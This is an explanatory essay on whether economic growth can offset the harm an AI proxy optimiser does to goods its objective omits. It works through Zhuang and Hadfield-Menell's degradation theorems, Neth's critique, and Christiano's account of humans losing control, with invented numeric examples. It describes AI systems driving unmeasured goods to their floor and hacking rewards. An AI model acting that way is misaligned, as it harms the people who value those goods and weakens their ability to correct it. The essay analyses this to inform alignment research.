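# Can Economic Growth Protect the Goods That an AI's Objective Leaves Out?

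## The question and how to judge it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Nobody can write down everything people want, so designers give a system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for the whole. Suppose AI systems run an entire firm. Its owners tell the systems to raise output, but nobody tells them to keep the river beside the factory clean. Clean water is then an omitted attribute, something people value that the proxy objective leaves out. If the firm's output grows tenfold over some years, does the river get cleaner or dirtier?

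Either answer is plausible. If the production process stays the same, ten times the output brings ten times the waste, and someone has to stop nine-tenths of it just to keep the discharge at its original level. On the other hand, the town around a firm that has grown tenfold is probably richer, with money for a treatment plant and residents who want water clean enough to swim in.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes the pessimistic answer on the scale of a whole society. Its first part contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder goals they stand for, such as fewer reported crimes with less crime, higher reported life satisfaction with a good life, and wealth on paper with effective control over resources. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured over a short period. Machine learning makes it far more powerful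 by letting people search through enormous numbers of strategies, so society becomes better at achieving the measurable goals than the harder ones. In Christiano's account, institutions hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue the measures, and the measures drift away from what they stood for. Corporations that maximise profit end up mostly manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces that minimise complaints end up suppressing them. People correct the measures for a while, until the whole system grows too complex for human reasoning to fix, and by then they have lost much of their ability to steer society.

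Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes a small precedent that doesn't involve AI. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime, and it feeds into officers' promotion and pay. In one year reported crime in New York was down 80 per cent, while officers interviewed put the real fall at around 40 per cent. These numbers are rough, since Clarke took them from a podcast, but they show that a proxy and the thing it stands for can both improve while the gap between them widens. Clarke thinks it plausible that the pressure on officers still left cities less safe than they would have been without it.

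The degradation result is the formal version of the worry. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that if a system maximises a proxy objective under a fixed resource limit and settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Under further conditions on what people value and how bad those lowest values are, overall welfare ends below any given level.

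### The growth objection

The growth objection starts from the fact that the resource limit in that model is fixed. Under a fixed limit, whatever goes into the target must eventually be taken from something else. If resources grow, the target can receive much more while other things also receive more. Better technology helps by raising output and by making it cheaper to clean up afterwards.

The last two centuries look like a long test of this idea. Firms pursued profit and governments came to track output, and neither measure includes child survival or free time. Yet global child mortality fell from around 43 per cent in 1800 to 22.5 per cent in 1950 and 4.5 per cent in 2015, according to Our World in Data, a site that compiles long-run statistics. Its *How child mortality has declined in the last two centuries* (2018) attaches substantial uncertainty to the 1800 figure, but even its cautious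 estimate is that more than a third of children died before the age of five. Workers in rich countries also gained leisure.

Air is the closest parallel to the river. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reports that American GDP rose by 349 per cent between 1970 and 2025, while total emissions of the six principal air pollutants fell by 78 per cent. Emissions per unit of output therefore fell to about a twentieth of their 1970 level. The gains vary by pollutant. EPA's *Air Quality Improves as America Grows* (2025) lists a 93 per cent fall in average concentrations of sulphur dioxide but only a 24 per cent fall for ozone.

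*Economic Growth and the Environment* (Grossman and Krueger, 1994) compared pollution with income per head across countries, using measurements of urban air quality and of oxygen levels, faecal contamination and heavy metals in rivers. It found no steady deterioration as countries grew. Most indicators got worse at first and then improved, with the improvement usually starting before income reached $8,000 a head. Taken at face value, these results suggest that pollution in the factory example would also get worse before it got better.

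This record seriously challenges the expectation that narrow targets ruin everything else. But the claim that nobody aimed at these goods is true only of the headline measure. The EPA credits cleaner air to technological advances and the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* explains that low child mortality requires good healthcare, nutrition, clean water, sanitation, maternal health and high living standards together. Parents, doctors, engineers and legislators worked for those things, and growth gave them more resources to do so. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than the objection needs, which is that growth has helped omitted goods where people who wanted them controlled some of the new resources. Torras and Boyce (1998) made a similar complaint about the pollution research, warning that readers might treat growth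 itself as the remedy and dismiss environmental concerns as a passing phase.

The counter-claim is also that some goods cannot be enlarged, and that growth may use them up. A firm that grows tenfold may want the whole riverbank, and extra output cannot make a second one. Rising wealth doesn't count against Christiano's story, because the story includes it. He writes that "People really will be getting richer for a while," and lists the appearance of prosperity among the easily measured goals that the system is pursuing. On that view, a rising output figure is poor evidence about the river, and finding out its condition requires testing the water. Clarke treats the general dispute as unresolved. Growth may deliver good enough technology fast enough to compensate for its externalities, the costs that fall on people outside a transaction, or those costs may become catastrophic first.

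### What a larger budget changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firm has 100 units of effort a week, counting labour, machine time and materials together, and that each unit can either make goods or treat waste water. That limit of 100 is the firm's budget. The feasible set contains every state of the world that the available resources and technology allow, such as 70 units on goods and 30 on treatment, or 60 and 20 with the other 20 idle. Its outer edge, where no units are idle, is the production possibility frontier, along which more goods always means less treatment. A firm instructed only to maximise output would put all 100 units into goods and none into treatment.

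Growth means a larger budget. If the budget rises to 1,000, the frontier moves outwards and the firm can spend 700 on goods and 300 on treatment. It can also spend 970 and 30, which keeps the old treatment plant running while waste multiplies, or 1,000 and 0. The larger feasible set includes outcomes with a cleaner river than was possible before and outcomes with a dirtier one, and its size alone does not determine where the firm ends up.

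How filthy the river gets depends on the floor, the lowest value an attribute can take. The river's floor might be lifeless water, which further dumping would not make worse. The floor also affects the stakes, since most people could tolerate an ornamental pond in its worst state but not unbreathable air.

Whether anyone defends the river depends partly on whether clean water is an unpriced good, one that people value but that no market price or target rewards anyone for supplying. A good can be left out of an AI's objective without being unpriced. The factory's objective can omit clean water while a water company downstream makes money by selling it, or while a regulator fines every discharge. Someone is then paid to protect the water even though the factory's AI attaches no value to it. The hard cases are goods that the optimiser's objective leaves out and that nobody else is paid or instructed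 to protect.

### Producible, fixed and shared-out goods

How much a larger budget can do also depends on the good itself.

A producible good is one that people can make more of by spending more on it. Treated water is an example, since building a second treatment plant increases the supply. When the omitted attribute is a producible good, growth can in principle protect it completely, provided somebody spends the money.

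Growth does not change the total quantity of a fixed-stock good. Land is the standard example. Spending more on land raises its price and changes who holds it and what they do with it, but the town has as many hectares as before. The hours in a day are also fixed, so growth gave people more leisure only by letting them meet their needs with fewer hours of work.

A relative-share good is one's portion of a total. The main example here is influence over collective decisions. If a town's wealth triples while the combined wealth of everyone competing for legislators' attention grows tenfold, the town is three times richer, but its share of the total has fallen to 30 per cent of what it was. Faster growth elsewhere therefore reduces a good of this kind even when one's own position improves in absolute terms. Christiano's deepest worry, that human values end up as one weak force among many, concerns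 a relative-share good.

Clarke gives the colonisation of New Zealand as a historical case in which Māori lost both land and influence this way. Trade with the British brought Māori tribes guns and metal tools, and at first made them better off in absolute economic terms. Each tribe had reason to trade, since those without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. In 1848 alone the British bought over 30 per cent of New Zealand for around NZ$225,000 in today's money. By 1872 they had a large say in the country's future, which Māori alone had controlled a century earlier. The case shows that early material gains can come before such a loss, but not that trade or growth would have been enough to produce it, because manipulation, confiscation and war caused much of it.

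Real goods are often mixtures. In the case of a river, clean water is producible, the riverbank is fixed, and the town's say over the factory's discharge permit is a share. Someone who asks whether growth will "save the river" should first decide which of these they mean.

### The questions in order

Answering six questions mostly settles whether economic growth can protect a good that an AI's objective leaves out. They are in this order because an unfavorable answer to an early question often makes the later ones irrelevant.

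1. Does the optimiser take all the new resources? If the factory's AI controls every added unit of effort and can turn it into output, treatment gets nothing at a budget of 100 and nothing at 1,000. Past growth passed through many hands, among them workers, tax offices and charities, and that is the main reason to be careful about projecting the historical record onto an economy that AI systems run.

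2. Do people with purchasing power want the good? Both parts of the question matter. Villagers downstream may want clean water badly and have no money to pay for it, and a wealthy town may prefer to buy swimming pools. Votes and laws can do the work of money here, as the Clean Air Act did.

3. Can more of it be made? For treated water, yes. For the riverbank, demand mostly decides who gets it.

4. Who keeps the gains? Competition may pass them on to customers as lower prices, or the owners of something scarce may collect them as rent, meaning income from owning what competition cannot reproduce. People who wanted the river clean and could pay for it at the start may not be the people with money later.

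5. Do institutions react in time? A law that arrives after the fish have gone may still clean the water without bringing them back. The timescale could be very short. In the comments under his essay, Christiano conceded that its first part was misleading on this point, because to an onlooker the period in which people could still have changed course might look brief. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubted that the intermediate stage would be stable at all. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it straight away to improve alignment further and to undo most of the damage from crude targets such as clicks, he argued, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly everything. If he is right, the early reaction decides almost the whole outcome.

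6. How long does growth last? A treatment plant needs money every year. If the budget stops growing while the factory's objective stays the same, the firm is back under a fixed limit, and every unit of effort that goes into clean water is again a unit it could have put into output.

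## What the theorem proves when resources are fixed

The model behind the degradation result has a human, who represents any designer, and a robot, which represents any AI system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the human cares about L attributes of the world, so a state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, where higher is better. A simplified version of the factory has two attributes, output and clean water. The human's true utility U assigns a value to every state, and it rises whenever any one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

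A function C represents scarcity, and the robot can reach a state s only if C(s) ≤ 0. For a firm with 100 units of effort, C(s) could be the effort that s requires, minus 100. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything always takes more resources. Each attribute has a floor b. The constraint and the floors define the feasible set.

The human can act on the world only through the robot, whose proxy objective depends on just J of the L attributes (J < L). The proxy strictly increases with each attribute it covers. From some initial state, the robot moves through feasible states so that the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is none. The route is otherwise unrestricted, and the model does not depend on a particular algorithm or on ill will towards the human.

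### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 is the degradation result itself: if the robot's path settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there.

Suppose the robot has settled at a maximum of the proxy while the river is still a little cleaner than its floor. If the river gets slightly dirtier, the new state needs less effort, because C is strictly increasing, and the proxy's value stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the river. The firm can use the spare effort to produce more. Since C is continuous, some small increase in output is feasible, and that increase raises the proxy. So the robot cannot have been at a maximum.

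The robot can make the same trade whenever the river is above its floor, however slightly, so it never stops at an intermediate level of protection. The argument doesn't use true utility, and the philosopher Sven Neth relies on this in *Against Proxy Optimization* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, 2026) to extend the theorem to a proxy that nobody values in itself. Suppose people care only about x but score the robot on y because the two have usually gone together. The robot then drives x to its floor, which would explain why correlations so often disappear once someone optimises for them.

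Theorem 1 requires the path to converge, but a robot might instead keep moving forever among states that the proxy ranks equally. This matters less than it seems to when the feasible set is closed and bounded, although neither paper includes this point. The proof shows that no state with an omitted attribute above its floor can maximise the proxy. If the proxy approaches its maximum along a path, those attributes must therefore approach their floors, whether or not the path converges.

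Three other limits are more serious. First, the theorem does not establish how long the descent takes, and Neth notes that any estimate of speed would need further assumptions about the route. Second, only the robot changes the world in the model. Neth allows that outside forces could keep an omitted attribute above its minimum, though he thinks it unwise to rely on them. Third, the theorem does not establish how bad the final state is, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that it may not even be suboptimal.

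### The same end state can be a loss or a gain

Neth gives a small example with two attributes, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, both floors are at zero, and the feasible states are those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each further unit of an attribute takes twice the resources of the one before, so a mixture uses fewer resources than an extreme with the same total utility. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32 and a utility of about 6.64.

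If the robot's proxy is x alone, the robot reduces y to zero, where y still uses 2⁰ = 1 of the 20 units, and puts the other 19 into x. Since 2 to the power 4.25 is about 19, the robot ends near (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25.

Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. People lose 1.75 if they started at (3, 3), where utility was 6, but gain 0.25 if they started at (2, 2), where utility was 4, even though the robot eliminates y in both cases.

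The difference comes from unused resources. The state (2, 2) uses only 8 of the 20 units, so a robot starting there could first raise x from 2 to 4 without changing y, raising utility to 6. Only then would it have to trade y for x, and it would gain only a quarter of a unit of x for two units of y. The model doesn't specify this order, but the net result is the same by any route. A commenter on the forum post *Constructing Goodhart* described a similar case with a circular boundary, in which raising the proxy helps across most of the space but does harm once the optimiser reaches the edge. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a system that recommends content, utility also rises at first and falls later.

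### How low the floor has to be

Theorem 2 is about how bad the end state is. For any utility level u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem *u-costly* if a robot that maximizes the proxy is certain to eventually bring true utility down to u or lower. They prove that, under one condition on U and C, every omitted attribute has a threshold for each proxy and each u, and the problem is u-costly if the attribute's floor lies below that threshold.

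The condition is that, for every u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded, even when the floors are ignored. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either unaffordable or worth less than u. Without the floors, an attribute can fall without limit, so the condition requires that no affordable gain elsewhere could make up for such a fall.

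The proof applies the trade from Theorem 1 at a different state. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy value among the feasible states worth at least u. Lowering the omitted attribute slightly from that state frees resources to increase something the proxy covers. This produces a feasible state with a higher proxy value than any feasible state worth u or more, so a robot heading for the maximum proxy value must end up among states worth less than u. The trade is possible only if the omitted attribute starts above its floor.

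The theorem includes a converse. If compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy, and a path that maximises it, along which true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

The choice of u comes first, and the threshold for the floor depends on it. Making the harm worse therefore requires assuming a lower floor, and reaching the "arbitrarily low overall utility" in the paper's abstract requires arbitrarily low floors. Neth keeps the floors in his example at zero, but moving the floor of y shows this dependence.

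| Floor of y | Where the robot ends | Utility there | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4, 2) | 6 | none | gain of 2 |
| 0 (Neth's case) | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | loss of 1.75 | gain of 0.25 |
| −1 | (4.29, −1) | 3.29 | loss of 2.71 | loss of 0.71 |
| −10 | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 | loss of 11.68 | loss of 9.68 |

The robot's reward hardly changes from the second row to the last, since x can never exceed 4.32 under this budget. The robot still keeps reducing y, for smaller and smaller improvements, until y reaches the floor. With a floor above 2, even the start at (3, 3) would lead to a net gain.

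For someone judging a real good, this makes the floor one of the first facts to establish.

### When compactness holds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a set of conditions that is enough to guarantee compactness. It uses a quantity they call *sensitivity*, the extra utility from a little more of an attribute divided by the extra resources that it takes. In economic language this is roughly value for money at the margin. Proposition 1 has three requirements:

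1. The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as people get more of it, and it eventually shrinks towards zero.
2. Utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. The benefit of cleaner water then doesn't depend on how much the firm produces, and neither does its cost.
3. One more unit of any attribute always costs at least some minimum amount, whatever the current level.

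The first is an ordinary assumption of diminishing returns, and the result depends on it. As the robot moves more resources to the attributes that the proxy covers, each added unit contributes less value, while each unit taken from the omitted attributes loses at least as much value as before. Eventually each further shift loses more value than it adds, and this remains true from then on.

The second condition is less realistic for the factory, where higher output increases the resources needed to reach any given level of cleanliness. That alone doesn't show that the river is safe, because the proposition's conditions are sufficient for compactness but not necessary. Neth's example violates the third condition, since the resources needed for a further unit of y approach zero as y falls far below zero. The set is still compact, because neither attribute can rise above 4.32, so neither can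 fall without limit while their sum stays above u.

### Two objections to compactness

Neth argues that compactness is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy does harm, and also too strong.

It is too weak because it can hold even when no harm follows. His example satisfies it, yet starting at (2, 2) still gives a slight gain. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only when the floors are low enough, and the actual floors may be too high.

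The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If no state could be worth less than zero, every affordable state would be worth at least zero, including states with one attribute at minus a million or minus a billion. The set of these states has no bound, so it isn't compact. But a lower limit on utility is hardly a reason to expect optimisation to go well. Neth shows this with an S-shaped function that maps the utility x + y into the range between 0 and 1 and preserves the ranking of all states. The robot still follows the same path to the same corner, and people who started at (3, 3) still prefer where they were, but Theorem 2 no longer applies. He adds that there are independent reasons to avoid unbounded utilities, because they create well-known problems for decisions under uncertainty.

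Both objections seem right, and they narrow what the second theorem shows. Harm can be unlimited only if the goods can fall without limit and utility can fall without limit with them. The objections don't affect Theorem 1, because it doesn't involve utility.

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that compare feasible states directly. The first, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Combined with Theorem 1, this means that the robot's final state is never the best one available. Neth defends Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If each attribute were a person with a claim on a fixed pot of resources, a sensible settlement would probably give something to at least one of the people the proxy ignores.

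Neth gives an example in which the condition fails. Suppose resources allow x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the robot gives up frees resources for one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Reducing x to its minimum therefore maximizes true utility, and omitting x from the objective does people no harm.

The second condition, *Actual Balance*, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Theorem 1 then implies that a robot whose path settles leaves people worse off than they started. In the example, the best feasible state with y at zero is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. Minimal Balance holds in both cases because the best state, near (3.32, 3.32), has y well above zero.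 Both conditions depend only on the ranking of states, so a lower limit on utility doesn't affect them.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Theorem 1 already puts the omitted attribute at its minimum, so the condition adds only that such states are worse than the present one. Neth finds this plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, but that is a claim about some omitted attribute or other, and it doesn't identify which. The condition is more useful as a test of whether, for a particular good, people would prefer any world achievable with the available resources, but with that good at its worst, to the one they have. There is surely no such world if the good is breathable air, but there are probably many if it is an ornamental pond.

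Neth also distinguishes two ways of measuring the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best feasible state and the state where the robot ends, which is 2.40 in the example. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting state and the end state. It is 1.75 when the robot starts from (3, 3) and −0.25 when it starts from (2, 2), because people gain in the second case. Historical evidence of improvement, such as the fall in child mortality, bears on actual proxy loss. It can show that people are better off than they were, but not how much better off they could have been with the same resources. Ideal proxy loss is also the most it would be worth giving up to find out what people really want and have the robot pursue that instead.

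### Mentioning an attribute may not be enough

All of these results concern what Neth calls subset proxies, which leave out some attributes. He points out that a proxy can also cover every attribute but get the weights wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Their proxies increase in every attribute people care about, but can trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate. If the feasible set is bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst state on the frontier, which is the set of states where improving any attribute means reducing another.

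Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It works within a budget for ingredients, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. Some objectives that reward both are still highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction is zero. Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist. They don't estimate how likely training is to produce one, and they acknowledge that even a badly weighted proxy of this type avoids waste.

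In Neth's example, gaining a small amount of y at the corner (4.25, 0) means giving up about one-nineteenth as much x. A proxy that gives y less than one-nineteenth of the weight of x therefore ends at the same corner as a proxy that ignores y.

### Which assumptions growth changes

A commenter on the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* described what is evidently this model and called the degradation result "extremely unsurprising, and perhaps misleading". The commenter objected to the limited budget, and the growth objection starts from the same point.

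Growth loosens the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, so the 20 units in Neth's example might become 200. New technology can also change the shape of C by reducing the resources that some attributes require relative to others. Both changes alter the feasible set, and therefore the comparisons on which Minimal Balance and Actual Balance depend. A state that uses every resource today may leave many unused after a decade of growth, and the gain from (2, 2) came from unused resources.

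Growth may also raise or lower the floors. A richer town can afford inspectors to enforce a minimum standard for the river, which counts as a higher floor in the model. But a larger industry can also do kinds of damage that a workshop could not, which lowers the floor.

Two other assumptions stay as they were. The first is that C increases in every attribute. As long as clean water takes effort that could have gone into output, the robot can make the trade in the proof of Theorem 1 with 1,000 units of effort just as it could with 100. The assumption fails if the factory needs clean river water for its boilers, because dirtying the river then reduces output, and the robot has a reason to keep the river as clean as the boilers require. Whether a good is useful to the optimiser in this way depends on the production process, and a larger budget doesn't make it so.

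The second is that the proxy leaves the attribute out. Even a small weight can keep an attribute above its floor if the budget is large enough. Under Neth's cost function, with y's floor at zero, a proxy that gives y one per cent of the weight of x lets y fall to its floor when the budget is 20. At any budget above 101, the same weight keeps y above its floor, because each further unit of x uses so much of the budget that the proxy scores higher with a little y. With a weight of zero, y ends at its floor under every fixed budget.

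## Where the optimiser ends up when resources grow

A summary in Rohin Shah's weekly Alignment Newsletter describes the budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model as "a fixed, finite resource". The only change needed to let it grow is to make the budget a function of time, B(t). This extension is not in their paper. A state s is then feasible at time t if the resources it requires, R(s), are at most B(t) and every attribute is at or above its floor. The original model is the case in which B is constant.

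The robot can make the exchange in the proof of Theorem 1, a slightly dirtier river for slightly more output, with a budget of any size. A robot that maximises the proxy at every date therefore always keeps the river's quality at its floor, and all of the growth goes into output.

The words "at every date" matter here because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the robot eventually approaches the maximum, which they call complete optimisation. That assumption is enough under a fixed budget but not under a growing one. In Neth's example, where a state uses 2ˣ + 2ʸ units and the proxy is x, suppose the robot leaves y at 3, where it uses 8 units. At a budget of 20, the robot then gets 0.66 units less x than it could. At a budget of 2,000, it gets 0.005 less. The shortfall shrinks towards zero as the budget grows, so the robot gets closer to the moving maximum without reducing y. In a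 rich enough economy, an optimiser that tolerates a small shortfall would leave y alone, although a strict one would still reduce it.

This depends on each additional unit of x taking more resources than the last. In the factory, every unit of effort produces the same amount of output, so moving 30 units of effort from water treatment to production adds the same output whether the budget is 100 or 1,000.

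### Repaying the loss without restoring the good

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

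The paper plots how utility changes during optimisation, but the end states are easy to work out by hand if the floors are at zero and the proxy is the plain sum of its two attributes. The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a total of 20, but the robot ends at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a total of 14.1. If the budget doubles to 200, the robot ends at (10, 10, 0, 0) and the total rises to 20, matching the best state under the original budget. At 3 per cent growth a year, the budget takes about 23 years to double.

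| Budget | Where the robot ends | Total utility | Best possible total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 20 | 5.9 |
| 200 | (10, 10, 0, 0) | 20 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 400 | (14.14, 14.14, 0, 0) | 28.3 | 40 | 11.7 |

So growth can make up for the loss in total utility without restoring either of the omitted goods, which remain at zero in every row. The shortfall from the best possible total utility also widens, because that total grows and the robot always achieves about 71 per cent of it.

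As the budget grows, Neth's Actual Balance condition eventually fails, but Minimal Balance still holds. Suppose today's state is (5, 5, 5, 5), which totals 20. With a budget of 100, the best state without diversity totals only 17.3. Any state with diversity at its floor is therefore worse than today's, so Actual Balance holds. Once the budget passes 133, some states without diversity total more than 20, and Actual Balance fails. Minimal Balance holds at every budget because the best state always divides resources equally among the four attributes. Actual proxy loss therefore eventually disappears, while ideal proxy loss keeps growing.

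### When no amount of growth can repay

The recovery depends on utility being a sum of the attributes, so that one more point of revenue makes up for one lost point of well-being, even when almost no well-being is left. King Midas, whose story opens Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, is a case where this fails. He starved because everything he touched turned to gold, and more gold would not have made up for the lack of food.

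Suppose instead that U = 1/(1/x + 1/y), and that the robot's proxy is x while y stays at its minimum of 1. Utility is 0.5 when x is 1, 0.75 when x is 3, 0.9 when x is 9, and 0.99 when x is 99, but it stays below 1 however large x gets. If people started at (3, 3), where utility was 1.5, no amount of growth in x can make them as well off as they were, and Actual Balance holds at every budget.

Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one good with another when their relative price changes. It is infinite for a sum and 0.5 for the function above. Both belong to a standard family of utility functions with constant elasticity. In that family, if the elasticity is below 1, the amount of the omitted good sets a limit on utility, however much people have of everything else. If it is above 1, enough of the other good can make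 up for losing all of the omitted one. At exactly 1, growth can make up for the omitted good being scarce, but not for losing all of it.

The elasticity is surely below 1 for breathable air and probably well above 1 for an ornamental pond. Many goods are harder to place, partly because the elasticity need not stay constant. People may accept some damage to a clean river in exchange for more income, but refuse any further damage once the river is nearly dead. Choices people made while a good was plentiful are then a poor guide to how bad its loss would be.

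### The race between growth and reallocation

Real optimisers don't reach the optimum of their objective, at least not at once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit faulty objectives, describes high proxy reward as a sign of real quality early in training. It stops being one later, when optimisation pushes the model towards unfamiliar outputs and superficial features dominate the score. The harm then depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which further optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful as very large errors become more common relative to very good outcomes.

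While the optimisation is unfinished, the omitted good still receives some share of the budget. Suppose that share shrinks at a rate r each year while the budget grows at a rate g. If each unit of resources always buys the same amount of the good, its quantity changes at g − r, so it increases only if g is greater than r. This is a simplification for judging cases, and neither rate appears in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

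Suppose the factory starts by spending 30 of its 100 budget units on water treatment, and its budget grows at 3 per cent a year. If treatment's share of the budget falls by 1 per cent a year, spending on treatment grows at 2 per cent and doubles in about 35 years. After 20 years it has reached about 45 units. If the share falls by 10 per cent a year, spending on treatment shrinks at 7 per cent and halves every ten years. After 20 years only about 7 units are left. The total budget is about 182 units by then in both cases, so nobody could tell from the growth rate alone whether spending on treatment was rising or falling.

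Sometimes the share falls quickly and then levels off. Growth always makes up the loss eventually, but this can take a long time. If the firm cuts the treatment share from 30 per cent to 3 per cent and keeps it there, a budget growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 77 years to bring treatment back to 30 units. At 30 per cent growth, it takes about eight years.

The race between growth and the falling share overstates how much growth helps when production itself causes the damage. In the slow case above, treatment rose from 30 units to 45 while production rose from 70 units to 137, so treatment per unit of production fell by about a quarter. If waste rises in step with production, the river gets dirtier even though the firm spends 50% more on cleaning it. For goods like this, the growth rate cancels out, and any fall in the share spent on treatment increases the damage unless production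 becomes cleaner, as American production did after 1970.

AI could raise both rates, and the answer to the growth objection depends a good deal on which rises more. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) offers a relevant theoretical model of individual workers, though it estimates neither rate. A worker divides a fixed budget of time and attention between doing tasks and supervising an AI tool. The tool does some mix of tasks well, so it lets the worker do more of some combinations of tasks but not others. Whether the worker adopts it depends on each task's shadow price, which is how much the worker's output would rise if they could do slightly more of that task.

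Supervision limits growth in this model because time spent checking the tool's work is taken from other tasks. But Koren and colleagues find that, near the point where tools become worth using, a small improvement in capability greatly widens the range of tools that workers adopt. Their model can also be extended to omitted goods. If a job's measured output doesn't include clean water, the shadow price of treating water is zero, and a worker who maximises that output will never adopt a tool that only treats water, however good the tool is. Even if AI made water treatment very cheap, the firm might use AI only to produce more.

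Reallocation looks easier to speed up than growth, though I would not treat this as a forecast. A firm can switch off its treatment plant in an afternoon, while doubling its capacity requires equipment, construction and staff. Very fast growth could still outpace fast reallocation. If g were 30 per cent and r were 10 per cent, treatment would grow by about 20 per cent a year. r also depends partly on people's choices, since those who want clean water may resist cuts to treatment or pay for more of it.

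### Where the exchange argument fails

A robot keeps taking resources from the river only if more output always raises its proxy. Suppose instead that the firm tells it to make 60 units a week and gives no credit for more. With a budget of 100, the robot meets its target with 40 units to spare, so it gains nothing by dirtying the river to free more effort. Growth helps a great deal when the target is fixed, because a target of 100 units would use up the whole original budget but only a tenth of a budget of 1,000.

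A robot that is indifferent to the river still has no reason to spare it, so the river's condition depends on who controls the spare units and on how the robot happens to make its 60 units. Its indifference also depends on having a target it can fully meet. If the objective is instead to make 60 units with the highest possible probability, stockpiles, backup machines and guards can each add a little more certainty, so the robot can always use more resources.

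Cross and colleagues have a related result about how easily people themselves are satisfied. In one of their models, the world has a finite number of states, and people and the AI each give every state a value between 0 and 1. Training ensures only that the two valuations differ on no more than a certain fraction of states. The AI's valuation is catastrophic if optimising it strongly enough is certain to bring human value down to its minimum. If people consider no state perfect, one wrong valuation is enough for catastrophe, because the AI may give its top score to the worst state. If people consider many states perfect, the AI has to misjudge all of them and one other state. Growth makes this safer only if it raises the proportion of states that people consider perfect, because it also adds states for the AI to misjudge.

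The exchange argument also assumes that whatever supports the omitted good can be turned into something the proxy rewards. Rain may keep a river clean, but a factory cannot use rain on its assembly line. Volunteers who clear litter from the bank may refuse to work for the firm. In such cases there are two budgets, and the robot can use up one without touching the other. This protection can weaken as technology improves, because a more capable firm finds uses for things that were once worthless to it. For example, a marsh that filtered the water for free becomes a building site once the firm can drain it cheaply.

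Finally, someone can raise the minimum level of the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a version in which the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and show that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the recommender example, a rule that keeps diversity and well-being at 5 each uses 50 units. If the budget grows to 200, the robot spends the remaining 150 units on raising revenue and engagement quality to 8.66 each. The total is 27.3, compared with 20 without the rule and 28.3 in the best possible state.

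With that floor in place, the growth objection is nearly right, but the floor has to keep rising. At a budget of 400, the same rule gives a total of 36.5 out of a possible 40. The rule also has to cover the right goods, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Technology can have the same effect as a rule if it makes the clean process cheaper than the dirty one, since the robot then has no reason to choose the dirty one.

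### When greater capability lowers the floor

Theorem 2 guarantees a serious loss only if the floor is low enough, and the floor may depend on what the optimiser is able to do. If the firm can only dump waste, the worst it can do is leave the river lifeless, but gaining the ability to divert the whole river for cooling lowers the floor to a dry bed.

Neth's example shows what happens if resources grow while floors fall. The calculations below extend it by lowering the floor of y each time the budget doubles.

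| Budget | Utility if the floor stays at 0 | Utility if the floor drops by 1 per doubling | Utility if the floor drops by 2 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 40 | 5.29 | 4.30 | 3.31 |
| 80 | 6.30 | 4.32 | 2.32 |

With a fixed floor, people who started at (3, 3) with a utility of 6 recover their loss once the budget reaches 65. If the floor drops by one unit per doubling, growth brings almost no benefit, because each doubling adds about one unit of x and removes one unit of y. If it drops by two, each doubling lowers their utility by about one unit. The proxy rises in all three columns.

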